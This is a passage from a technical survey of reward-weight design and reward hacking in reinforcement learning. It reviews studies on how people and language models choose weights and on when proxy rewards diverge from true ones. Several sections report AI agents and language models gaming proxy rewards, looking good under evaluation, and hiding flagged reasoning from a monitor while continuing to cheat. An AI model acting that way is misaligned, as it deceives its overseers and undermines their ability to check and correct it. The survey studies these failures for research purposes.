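The group shown the largest difference was best at choosing the policy with the higher average score across 18 boards. Its advantage was greatest when the update made the agent worse, when it chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board. Seeing the original board helped people judge performance on that board. When an update improved performance there, they chose correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the group shown the largest difference.

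The reported test statistics are too large for one result per person, which suggests that the significance tests count each round separately. Repeated choices by the same person are usually related, so the p-values may be too small. The 30-point difference on harmful updates is still substantial.

Participants were about equally satisfied with all three kinds of comparison, so satisfaction was a poor guide to how well they judged updates. The method also needs a known scoring rule to find the most informative board. An owner who is unsure of the weights has no such rule, but could look for situations where the number of deliveries, steps or breakages changes most after the edit. One striking example still may not represent the agent's usual behaviour.

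### Inspecting the reward instead of the policy

Inspecting the reward function might seem easier than inspecting thousands of decisions, particularly when the reward is a neural network. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* tested this with networks trained to predict the true reward in small grids and Atari games. The researchers mapped which parts of the image affected each network's output, then changed the images to check their interpretation.

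In one grid, the agent earned 1 point for covering a goal square that appeared in one of two corners. The reward network had learned to give a high reward whenever no goal was visible, because the agent hid the goal by standing on it. The researchers then put goals in both corners, so that one always stayed visible. The network's output was now about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Agents trained on these incorrect values performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still earned more than anything else.

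The Atari results were similar. In the submarine game Seaquest, the network relied on the score display, and its output became much noisier when the researchers removed the display. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, removing the score did not change the output. Based on this inspection, we would expect removing the score to do more harm in Seaquest. The next table shows the game points agents earned after training on each reward.

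| Game | True reward | Learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

Relative to agents trained on the true reward, the Seaquest agents did better without the score display than with it, while the Breakout agents did slightly worse. The exact shares are uncertain because the results include no measure of variation between training runs. But the results don't suggest that the network with the noisier output produced a relatively worse policy.

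The same problem arises when the designer knows every weight. A designer who knows that the reward subtracts 2 points per step and 7 per vase still can't tell from those weights alone what the delivery robot will do at the Fork. The robot's choice also depends on the building's layout, which makes the long route four steps longer than the short one and isn't specified in the reward.

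## How people and language models choose weights

Designers can't tell from the weights alone what an agent will do, so they usually choose weights by trial and error, repeating the loop of training, watching and editing described in the first section. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight research teams that described how they designed their rewards. All eight wrote a linear reward, then adjusted the weights or terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

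The loop can end too early. Suppose the delivery robot's owner starts with wT = 1 and wB = 3, sees the robot break a vase, raises wB to 5, sees it take the long route and stops adjusting the weights. The new weight works in this building because the detour adds only four steps. In a building where the detour adds six, the same robot would break the vase.

### Trial and error by experts

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning work through this loop. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for a task called Hungry Thirsty.

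In this task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. The true score is the number of steps without hunger, out of 200. Participants set four rewards, one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. These are reward weights because each multiplies a term that is 1 in one condition and 0 in the others.

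Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy did not achieve the best true score for at least one placement of the food and water. Many of these rewards worked in the easier layouts. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the right policy, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to how participants thought about rewards. In 83% of the sessions, participants judged how good each condition was in itself and gave better conditions higher rewards. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant chose rewards of −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because the agent collects 0.3 points on most steps without looking for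 food.

The study also found that 15 of 22 participants (68%) had overfitted their reward to a particular algorithm or its settings. The 22 exclude eight participants who had tried only one reward or had submitted one that failed even in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues trained agents on every reward a participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if an earlier reward clearly beat the final one with any of these algorithms. In one case, an earlier reward gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode, while the final one gave 0.2.

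This definition is fairly lenient because the required difference was 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, or four steps per episode, and each earlier reward had three chances to reach it. The test also did not include the participant's own algorithm, so some participants may have chosen a reward that was worse even with the algorithm they used.

Booth and colleagues found stronger evidence in a computer experiment. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 settings of the four numbers and ranked the settings by true score, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward's rank under one discount factor or learning rate barely predicted its rank under another. Random variation may explain part of this, since each score was an average over only ten runs. But in a check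 with 1,000 runs, agents trained on one reward scored about seven times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

### Comparing weights with a person's ranking

A designer can also check weights without training an agent. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this. A person ranks some trajectories, which are records of what happened in particular runs. The designer then ranks the same trajectories by their total reward and measures how well the two rankings agree:

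σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner likes the long route best, and would rather the robot stay put than take the short route and break a vase.

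| Weights | Ranking by total reward | P | Q | X | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wT = 1, wB = 7 | long (4), short (1), stay (0) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| wT = 1, wB = 8 | long (4), short and stay tied (0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 |
| wT = 1, wB = 9 | long (4), stay (0), short (−1) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| wT = 1.7, wB = 9 | stay (0), long (−0.2), short (−2.4) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

Raising wB from 7 to 9 at wT = 1 doesn't change the best policy, but it increases the coefficient to 1 because the short route now ranks below staying at the Dock. However, the coefficient counts every pair equally, so the first and last rows both score 0.33 even though the robot delivers the parcel under the first and never leaves the Dock under the last.

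The coefficient doesn't change if the designer multiplies all the weights by the same positive number. In endless discounted tasks, adding potential-based shaping doesn't change it either, provided the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The coefficient depends on which trajectories the person ranks, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing ones that show clearly different behaviour. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with those based on 1,200.

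In a test of the coefficient, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They always saw both rewards and a ranking of 12 trajectories. With this information alone, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw each reward's coefficient, and to 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Their average workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and to 1.83 with both aids.

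The ranking in this study came from the true score, so it had none of the inconsistencies of a person's judgement. Participants could also do well by picking whichever reward had the higher coefficient. The study therefore shows that the coefficient is a good guide to these rewards, but gives less evidence on whether it helps people set weights themselves.

A second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, and one of the researchers had already chosen the better landing in each pair. After every edit, all participants saw each clip's total reward under their weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

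Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but the groups were very small. The standard error for the five people without the coefficient was 0.20, about the largest possible for five success rates that average 20%, so one person's weights must have worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never. If one more person's weights had worked as well, that group's average would have doubled to about 40%.

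The group with the coefficient also reported about 30% less workload, but still made an average of 44 edits, versus 50 in the other group. Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed a way to train a reward model directly on the coefficient. For each pair, they replace the count of +1 or −1 with a smooth function of the difference in total reward, so that gradient-based training can improve the coefficient. In Lunar Lander and two other control tasks, reward models trained this way matched or outperformed those trained with the standard loss for human preferences.

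### Choosing from a map of behaviours

Another approach is to show the designer many behaviours at once and work back from the best one to its weights. Shi, Zhu and colleagues, in *Interactive Reward Tuning* (2024), built a visual interface for this. It relies on a policy that takes the weights as an input. The designer's search then goes as follows:

1. The program samples many weightings and records how the agent behaves under each.
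2. It measures how similar the recorded movements are and draws each behaviour as a point on a two-dimensional map, with similar behaviours close together.
3. The designer selects a group of points and sees the range of weights behind them, sample videos, and charts of the agent's movements and rewards.
4. The designer keeps the promising groups and repeats the search among them. When the weights are settled, further training refines the policy for them.

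In one example, a simulated two-legged robot has to do the splits. The reward has four terms, which measure the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straightness of the legs, and straightness of the torso. A map of the resulting behaviours shows two groups. In the larger group, the weights on straightness are high, and the robot keeps its body straight and falls over. In the other, the robot attempts the splits, so the designer searches within that group and filters out attempts that end with the torso on the ground.

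A map of behaviours suits reward weights because many different weights can produce the same behaviour. With wB = 5, the delivery robot has only three behaviours however many step penalties the owner tries, and the map would group all penalties above 2.5 together. The map also gives the designer weights to use in further training, unlike ACORD's sliders, which set targets for the behaviour itself.

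Shi and colleagues compared their map with pairwise choices, in which a user repeatedly picks the better of two behaviours. Simulated users searched for a target among 200 random points, and utility was 1 minus the normalised distance from the target. After 15 queries on average, users reached a utility of 0.954 with the map and 0.929 with pairwise choices. Under a second model of how users make mistakes, the figures were 0.972 and 0.904.

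These differences are modest, and the simulation favoured the map in two ways. The simulated users' preferences depended directly on positions on the map, so nearby points were always about equally good. Judging a whole group of behaviours also counted as one query, the same as comparing two, although a real person would probably need more time to judge a group. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that users without experience of visual analysis would need training, which might take longer than making pairwise choices.

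### Weights as evidence

All these methods are meant to help people find better weights. Another approach accepts that the weights may be wrong and has the robot treat them as evidence of what the designer wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers test weights in particular environments. If two sets of weights produce the same behaviour there, the designer's choice between them reveals little. The chosen weights are therefore good evidence of what the designer wants in situations the designer had in mind, but poor evidence of what the designer wants in new ones.

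Let w̃ be the weights the designer chose, M the environment in which the designer tested them, and Ṽ the value vector of the resulting behaviour in M. The probability that the true weights are w is then

P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·Ṽ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the designer's choice. The product w·Ṽ measures how well the resulting behaviour scores if w is right. The number β sets how reliably the designer is assumed to choose good weights. Z(w) is the sum (or integral) of the same exponential over all the weights the designer could have chosen, so the formula compares the designer's choice with the alternatives.

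For example, suppose wT = 1, β = 1, and the owner's true vase penalty is equally likely to be 1 or 7. The owner can enter either number, and the robot always takes the best route for the number entered. In the usual building, entering 7 leads to the long route and entering 1 leads to the short one. If the true penalty is 7, the long route scores 4 and the short one scores 1, so the owner enters 7 with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹) = 0.95. If the true penalty is 1, the long route scores 4 and the short one scores 7, so the owner enters 7 with probability 0.05. When the owner enters 7, the true penalty is therefore 7 with probability 0.95.

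If the owner tested the robot in a building without vases, the robot would take the short route with either penalty, so both penalties would remain equally likely to be the right one. The owner may have left the penalty at 1 without ever thinking about vases.

### Planning for the worst case

If this robot moves to the building with the vase and takes the penalty of 1 literally, it breaks the vase. If it uses the average of the two possible penalties, which is 4, the two routes tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample plausible weights and choose the behaviour with the highest worst-case score across the sample. The long route scores 4 under both penalties, while the short route scores 7 under one and 1 under the other, so the robot takes the long route.

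The worst case depends on what the robot compares each route with. The scores above are relative to staying at the Dock, which scores 0. If the robot instead measures scores relative to the short route, the short route scores 0 under both penalties and the long route scores −3 or +3. The long route then has the lower worst case, so the robot takes the short route and breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found this problem and compared several reference points. The average behaviour from the training environment worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between their training and test environments.

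Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps of dirt, grass and target squares, along with lava, which the reward's designer had not considered. A robot that took the designer's reward literally often went through the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning mostly avoided it. This worked even when the robot received only raw sensor readings, with no term for lava. It worked less well when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. They explain that the labels are a non-linear function of the sensor readings, which makes it harder to infer the true reward and how uncertain it is.

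A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. They suggest that the robot should use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. Their experiments used programmed designers rather than people.

### One environment at a time

If chosen weights are treated as evidence of the true weights, the designer doesn't need to find one setting that works in every environment. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets people choose separate weights for each environment, then multiplies the probabilities from the separate choices to estimate a single set of true weights.

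Suppose the owner has two buildings and wT = 1. In the first, the detour adds four steps and the owner wants the robot to take it. In the second, it adds seven steps and the owner would rather lose the vase. The owner sets wB = 20 for the first building and wB = 1 for the second. Each setting works in its own building but fails in the other. But the first choice suggests that the true penalty is above 4, and the second suggests that it is below 7. A penalty such as 5.5, which the owner never entered, would work in both buildings.

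Ratner and colleagues recruited 30 people online to set weights with sliders for five small grids, and showed them the path to produce in each one. Participants did the task once with separate weights for each grid and once with a single set for all five. A second study used a simulated or physical task of planning the movements of a seven-jointed robot arm near a person and fragile objects. Across the two studies, separate weights took 51.4% less time on average than a single set and received ratings for ease of use that were 84.6% higher. The resulting behaviour also lost 69.8% less true reward in new environments.

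In further tests with varied sets of environments, the average advantage was smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less lost reward. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and the two methods performed about equally well when every environment contained most of them. Ratner and colleagues found that the method helps most when it splits a hard problem into easier ones.

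### Looking for hard test environments

The test environments also determine how much we can learn from the designer's weights. If the owner has already chosen wB = 7 for the building with the four-step detour, testing another building with the same detour adds little information. A building with a seven-step detour is more useful, because it separates penalties below 7 from those above.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that chooses which environment a designer considers next when setting reward weights. The program keeps a large sample of weights that fit the designer's choices so far. For each available environment, it estimates how much the designer's next answer would reduce the uncertainty about the true weights, then proposes the environment with the largest expected reduction. The designer revises the weights to work there, and the program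 updates its sample. The current weights tend to fail in the proposed environments, so the designer finds the failures during development.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified driving task with both simulated designers and robotics experts. The car had to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and obstacles, and its reward was a weighted sum of six terms. The method found more difficult test environments and improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly. But it can only propose environments from the set it has, and He and Dragan warn that the car may still fail in unanticipated ways if it drives in very different conditions.

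### When the model of the designer is wrong

Inverse reward design and the methods based on it assume that designers usually choose weights that work well in the environments they test, and that worse choices are less likely. Booth and colleagues think their results support treating rewards as evidence of what the designer wants, because many participants' rewards worked in some layouts and failed in others.

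Their results also show that most participants made a systematic error by judging each condition separately and overlooking how rewards add up. Suppose the delivery robot's owner wants a vase penalty of 7 but enters 1, reasoning that one broken vase and one step are both single events. In the usual building, the formula with β = 1 gives a probability of 0.95 that the owner wants a penalty of 1, so the robot would break vases.

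Lowering β to 0.1 reduces this probability to 0.57. But it also makes the robot learn less from good choices, such as when an owner correctly enters 7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of errors is simple and propose studying systematic mistakes. They also point out that the method can't work well if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. For example, if the owner cares about noise but the reward has no term for it, better estimates of wT and wB won't make the robot quieter.

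### Language models as editors

Language models can now do much of the work of designing and revising rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes an early method, Language to Rewards, in which a model turns a user's instruction for a robot into code that sets the weights of existing reward terms. A planner immediately computes the robot's movements, and the user types corrections. In Eureka, a later method, a language model writes the whole reward program, including the terms.

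In one round of Eureka, a language model reads the environment's source code and a description of the task, then writes several reward programs. Eureka trains an agent on each and keeps the program whose agent has the best task score. It then gives the language model a summary of how each reward term changed during training, and the model writes revised programs. In one round on a button-pressing task, agents trained on eight rewards had success rates from 0% to 89%.

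The paper introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs Eureka and similar methods under the same conditions. Researchers from the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellowship programme compared six published methods on simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5, a language model, wrote all the rewards. Most searches trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight. REvolve, which keeps several groups of rewards and combines the good rewards, did best of the six on three of the four sets of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest.

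The researchers also tested 30 design choices, such as adding advice on reward design to the prompt or keeping a larger population of rewards. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its work
- summarising the feedback it receives
- judging rewards by task success
- evaluating each policy at the point in training where it earned the most of its own reward

A short search over combinations of simple choices then produced two methods that outranked all six published ones.

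Later rounds brought smaller improvements. The researchers think this is because most of the programs are weighted sums and later revisions mainly tune the weights. As further evidence, they cite EPIC distance, which compares rewards without training. On ten robot-arm tasks, the distance between each round's best reward and the benchmark's own reward rose slightly over five rounds. This shows that the search wasn't moving towards the benchmark's reward, but it doesn't show how much of each revision consisted of changes to weights.

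Feedback still helped on some difficult tasks. In another experiment, Eureka wrote 16 candidate rewards in total, and the researchers varied the number of rounds. The number of rounds made no difference on seven of the ten tasks. On the other three, which were harder, writing all 16 in a single round gave the worst results.

Each set of tasks used one learning algorithm, so the benchmark doesn't test whether the rewards would work with others. Booth and colleagues' results suggest this is worth testing, because an automated search could fit a reward to one algorithm, as a person can.

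### High scores and bad movements

Selecting rewards by score may also produce behaviour that nobody wanted. On a humanoid robot's walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, and the robots flailed instead of walking or crawling normally. The researchers then wrote two simple policies by hand, which hopped backwards or rocked in place and earned similar rewards. The problem therefore lay at least partly in the benchmark's reward, which didn't require the robot to move like a person.

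In the most serious example, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's main reward, but at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on a separate reward designed to reflect patients' preferences.

Only two people, both co-authors of the paper, provided the human ratings. Their ratings of whether a robot had completed its task agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation for naturalness was only 0.54. A larger group of independent raters might therefore judge some of the movements differently. The simulator measured the force on the patient's arm, so that result doesn't depend on the raters.

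Video can hide quantities that matter, such as contact force. The raters' judgements of task completion correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on the robot-arm tasks, but at only 0.36 on the patient-care tasks. Automated methods that use a vision-language model to judge images of the robot face the same difficulty. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, such a model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The researchers noticed this when they watched the clips, and rendered them again from a better angle.

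## Weight edits, reward hacking and safety

An agent trains on a proxy reward, while the true reward expresses what the designer wants. A humanoid robot that earns a high proxy reward by flailing is exploiting a mismatch between the two. Editing the reward weights can remove such a mismatch or create a new one.

### When two sets of weights can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when an improvement under one reward can be a loss under another. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

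J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no two policies meet this condition, the pair is unhackable.

Suppose the delivery robot's true weights are wT = 1 and wB = 5, but it trains at wT = 2 and wB = 5. Moving from the long route to the short one raises its proxy reward from −2 to 1 and lowers its true reward from 4 to 3, so the pair is hackable. The definition applies the same way whichever reward is the true one. If the owner really loses 2 points per step, the new weights (wT = 2) are the true ones and the old weights (wT = 1) were the proxy.

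A wrong set of weights can be harmless when the agent has few policies to choose from. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each room has its own weight. If the true weights are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that weights the rooms equally never reverses a preference, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the third room is really worth 3, the proxy wrongly favours cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the third alone.

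When policies may choose actions at random, almost every edit creates a hackable pair. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. For weights, the reason is geometric. Scale the old weights w and the new weights w′ to length 1, which changes no ranking, and let u = w′ − w. If the two differ,

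w′·u = 1 − w·w′ > 0 and w·u = w·w′ − 1 < 0

Any policy change that moves the value vector slightly along u therefore raises the expected return under the new weights and lowers it under the old ones. Such a change is usually possible with stochastic policies, because their value vectors fill a continuous region.

The delivery robot's value vectors fill only a flat triangle, so a few weight edits don't create a hackable pair. For example, changing (wT, wB) from (1, 5) to (1.2, 5.5) multiplies the total of every course by 0.7 and leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. But any change from (1, 5) to wT alone creates a hackable pair.

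Even raising wT from 1 to 1.01 does so. Compare a robot that always takes the short route with one that takes the long route on 75.5% of trips and stays at the Dock on the rest. The short route earns less under the old weights (3 against 3.02) and more under the new ones (2.98 against 2.975). Training wouldn't normally settle on either policy, and the loss under the old weights is 0.02 points. Looking only at nearly optimal policies, or at nearly deterministic ones, doesn't avoid the problem, because Skalse and colleagues prove that the same theorem applies to both sets.

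More weight changes are unhackable when only deterministic policies are considered. Among the robot's three courses, raising wT from 1 to any value up to 1.25 is unhackable, because the routes tie at 1.25 and swap ranks only above it. A reward that changes gradually can't reverse a preference without first passing through a tie. Skalse and colleagues use this idea to prove that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable alternative reward ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem, because the theorem fails when the policies' visit counts all lie on one line. For example, if a robot has only two courses, any reward that distinguishes them ranks them either the same way as before or the opposite way.

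A reward is hackable if a harmful improvement exists, but Skalse and colleagues stress that training is far from guaranteed to find it. They suggest counting a conflict only when the loss of true reward exceeds some tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5 points, raising wT to 1.01 would pass and doubling wT would fail.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic attempt to measure how often training finds harmful improvements. They built nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. To see what happens as agents become more capable, they varied the number of network parameters by two to four orders of magnitude.

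| Task | Type of error | Error in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | misweighting | acceleration penalty too light | no | no |
| Traffic | misweighting | lane-change penalty too light | yes | yes |
| Traffic | different measure | velocity in place of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | narrower scope | velocity measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
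| COVID-19 rules | misweighting | health cost too light | no | no |
| COVID-19 rules | different measure | political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid (Atari) | misweighting | weight on movement too low | no | no |
| Riverraid (Atari) | different measure | shooting penalty included | no | no |
| Blood glucose | different measure | health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and in four of those cases behaviour changed abruptly at some network size. When the traffic proxy rewarded average velocity, small networks let cars merge onto the highway and slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars. This raised average velocity, because most cars were already on the highway, but it also raised average commuting time, because the stopped cars never got through.

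Only one of the four misweighted proxies in this table counts as harmful, but other results in the same paper make it less certain that wrong weights are safer than wrong terms. For Riverraid, Pan and colleagues also varied the training time. The true reward was for surviving and moving smoothly, and the proxy gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but further training on the proxy then lowered the true reward. The table lists this misweighting as harmless, probably because it records the effect of network size.

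The traffic results raise a similar doubt. For a later experiment, one of the researchers labelled trained policies as acceptable or problematic. Seven of ten policies were labelled problematic under one traffic misweighting and nine of twelve under the other, although the table lists only one of the two misweightings as harmful. The researcher judged each policy relative to the others, so the labels don't directly contradict the table. The distinction between types is also slight. Leaving out the political cost of COVID-19 rules is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and counting that proxy as a misweighting would make two of five misweightings harmful.

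In most cases, the true reward fell even though the proxy and true rewards were strongly and positively correlated over sampled runs. The correlation was usually lower for trained agents than for agents early in training. A designer who compares old and new weights on recorded trips could therefore find close agreement and still get a bad policy after retraining.

### Later results with language models

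Language models can also exploit a proxy, though this may be because they never find anything better. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned small grid tasks into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The agent receives an observed reward in each task, and some tasks also have a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants.

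In the Boat Race task, the agent should complete laps, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. All the models learned to step back and forth over one tile. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward near 0. Completing laps would have earned about 50 on both. Before training, the models scored near the bottom on both measures, so training produced the gap between observed and hidden reward.

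The figures also show that stepping back and forth wasn't the best policy for the observed reward. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failure to exploration, because the models immediately found an easy source of reward and never sampled a full lap. Finer credit for individual steps didn't help in the two tasks where they tried it. In another task, prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. A small entropy bonus had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the models write incoherently. The experiment kept the rewards fixed, so it shows how a proxy can mislead training but not what changing the weights would do.

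*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also reports a sudden shift at a threshold in model size, in one environment. Visible reward hacking appeared only in models that, when probed, also showed signs of modelling the evaluator, such as predicting what it would accept. Instruction-tuned models scored higher on the same probes than their base versions in all three model families tested, so size isn't the only factor.

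Such failures can be hard to see. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a large model that exploits its proxy rarely collapses completely and more often learns to look good under evaluation.

### Repair by a heavier penalty

The usual response to bad behaviour is to penalise it more. Suppose the owner has set wT = 1.5 and wB = 5, and the robot breaks vases. Raising wB above 6 fixes this, because the short route then earns less than the 1 point the long route earns.

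At wT = 2, the same repair makes the robot stay at the Dock, which earns 0. The short route earns 6 − wB, so the robot stops breaking vases once wB passes 6, but the long route earns −2 whatever the vase penalty. When a penalty is heavy enough, the agent chooses among the policies that incur it least, and the other weights determine which one it chooses. For this robot, those policies are staying and taking the long route. Neither breaks a vase, so wB can't affect the choice between them. Raising the delivery reward to 13 would increase the long route's total to 1, making it the best policy for any wB above 8.

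*Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) describes a language model for text and images whose answers grew shorter, and often incomplete, as training raised its accuracy reward. A penalty for short answers stabilised answer length.

*OrderGrad* (2026) tested a penalty in the other direction. A Qwen model trained with GRPO earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost up to 0.2 points in proportion to the answer's length. It performed poorly and its outputs collapsed. One possible cause is that almost empty answers earned more than full-length attempts on hard problems. An almost empty answer earns about 0, while a full-length attempt with probability p of success earns p − 0.2 on average, which is negative when p is below 0.2. Group normalisation may have made this worse, because when every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards differ only because of length.

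*OrderGrad* avoided the collapse by applying the length penalty only to the two longest answers in each group and the correctness reward to the top two. This removed extremely long answers and largely preserved the chance of solving a problem within several attempts.

Time penalties can also lead agents to end an episode early. In a grid task where each step loses 1 point, the smaller models that Çağatan and Zhao trained walked into water, which ended the episode, instead of looking for the goal. The researchers think the models misidentified the water as the goal, and that the step penalty reinforced the error because wandering lost more points than ending quickly. One run with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but the other runs at that size did not reach it reliably. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving without shooting, and some of them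 exploited a bug that halts the plane at the start of a level.

Changing a weight may also fail to move behaviour in the intended direction. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) found that a reasoning model's answers became too long both when the length reward had less weight than the accuracy reward and when it had more. The paper attributes the second case to a difference in scale, which let accuracy dominate the updates despite its smaller weight. In the process-model study by Rombach and colleagues, extra weight on syntax lowered the syntax score. Liu and colleagues changed the length term so that only correct answers earned it, and found that this kept their model from optimising for short answers at the start of training.

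### When the bad behaviour changes form

A weight multiplies a measurement, so a heavier penalty discourages only what the sensor records. Suppose the robot can break the vase and then spend two extra steps sweeping up the pieces, which keeps the sensor from counting the breakage. At wT = 1, breaking the vase and sweeping up earns 10 − 4 = 6, while the plain short route earns 8 − wB and the long route earns 4. If the owner raises wB past 2, the robot starts to sweep up and the recorded breakages fall to zero, but no vase penalty will make it take the long route. The owner has to change the measurement, for example by counting the vases at the end of each day.

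Penalising a language model for reasoning that a monitor flags as cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating. Xu describes this shift as a possible result of naively patching a reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose a more targeted repair. It leaves the designer's weights alone and adds a learned correction for particular transitions:

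1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare its trips with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates past human decisions, and ask a person which trip in each pair is better.
3. Fit a correction that agrees with the answers. Keep it close to zero on pairs that the original reward already ranked correctly. On the other pairs, prefer lowering the reward of the worse trip to raising that of the better one.
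4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

One of their tests used a grid in which the agent should water tomatoes but earns reward for tomatoes that look watered, and visiting one square makes them look watered when they aren't. The others used the traffic, COVID-19 and glucose simulators. In all four tasks, by the end of training, the method matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned a reward from scratch. The alternatives' performance was often less stable as more preferences arrived, which the researchers attributed to small changes in reward causing large changes in the policy.

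These results come from three random seeds, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. In the glucose task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, with noise-free preferences and some further assumptions, the repaired and true rewards are unhackable once the policy stops changing. But the guarantee covers only the learned policy and the reference policy, so longer training might still lead to a worse one.

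In the glucose task, the choice of true reward depends on whose interests it is meant to represent. Pan and colleagues used treatment cost as the true reward, to represent a patient who can't afford more expensive treatment, and health risk as the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the patient's health as the true reward and a proxy that put low cost first.

Another approach adjusts the weights automatically. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) lowers the influence of a reward wherever several estimates of its long-term value disagree or human ratings of it vary. Singha reports that, with simulated human raters, the method reduced incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with standard methods. The method assumes that errors in the reward are larger where there is more disagreement, so it would not detect a wrong vase penalty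 that the owner is sure of.

### Who makes the edit

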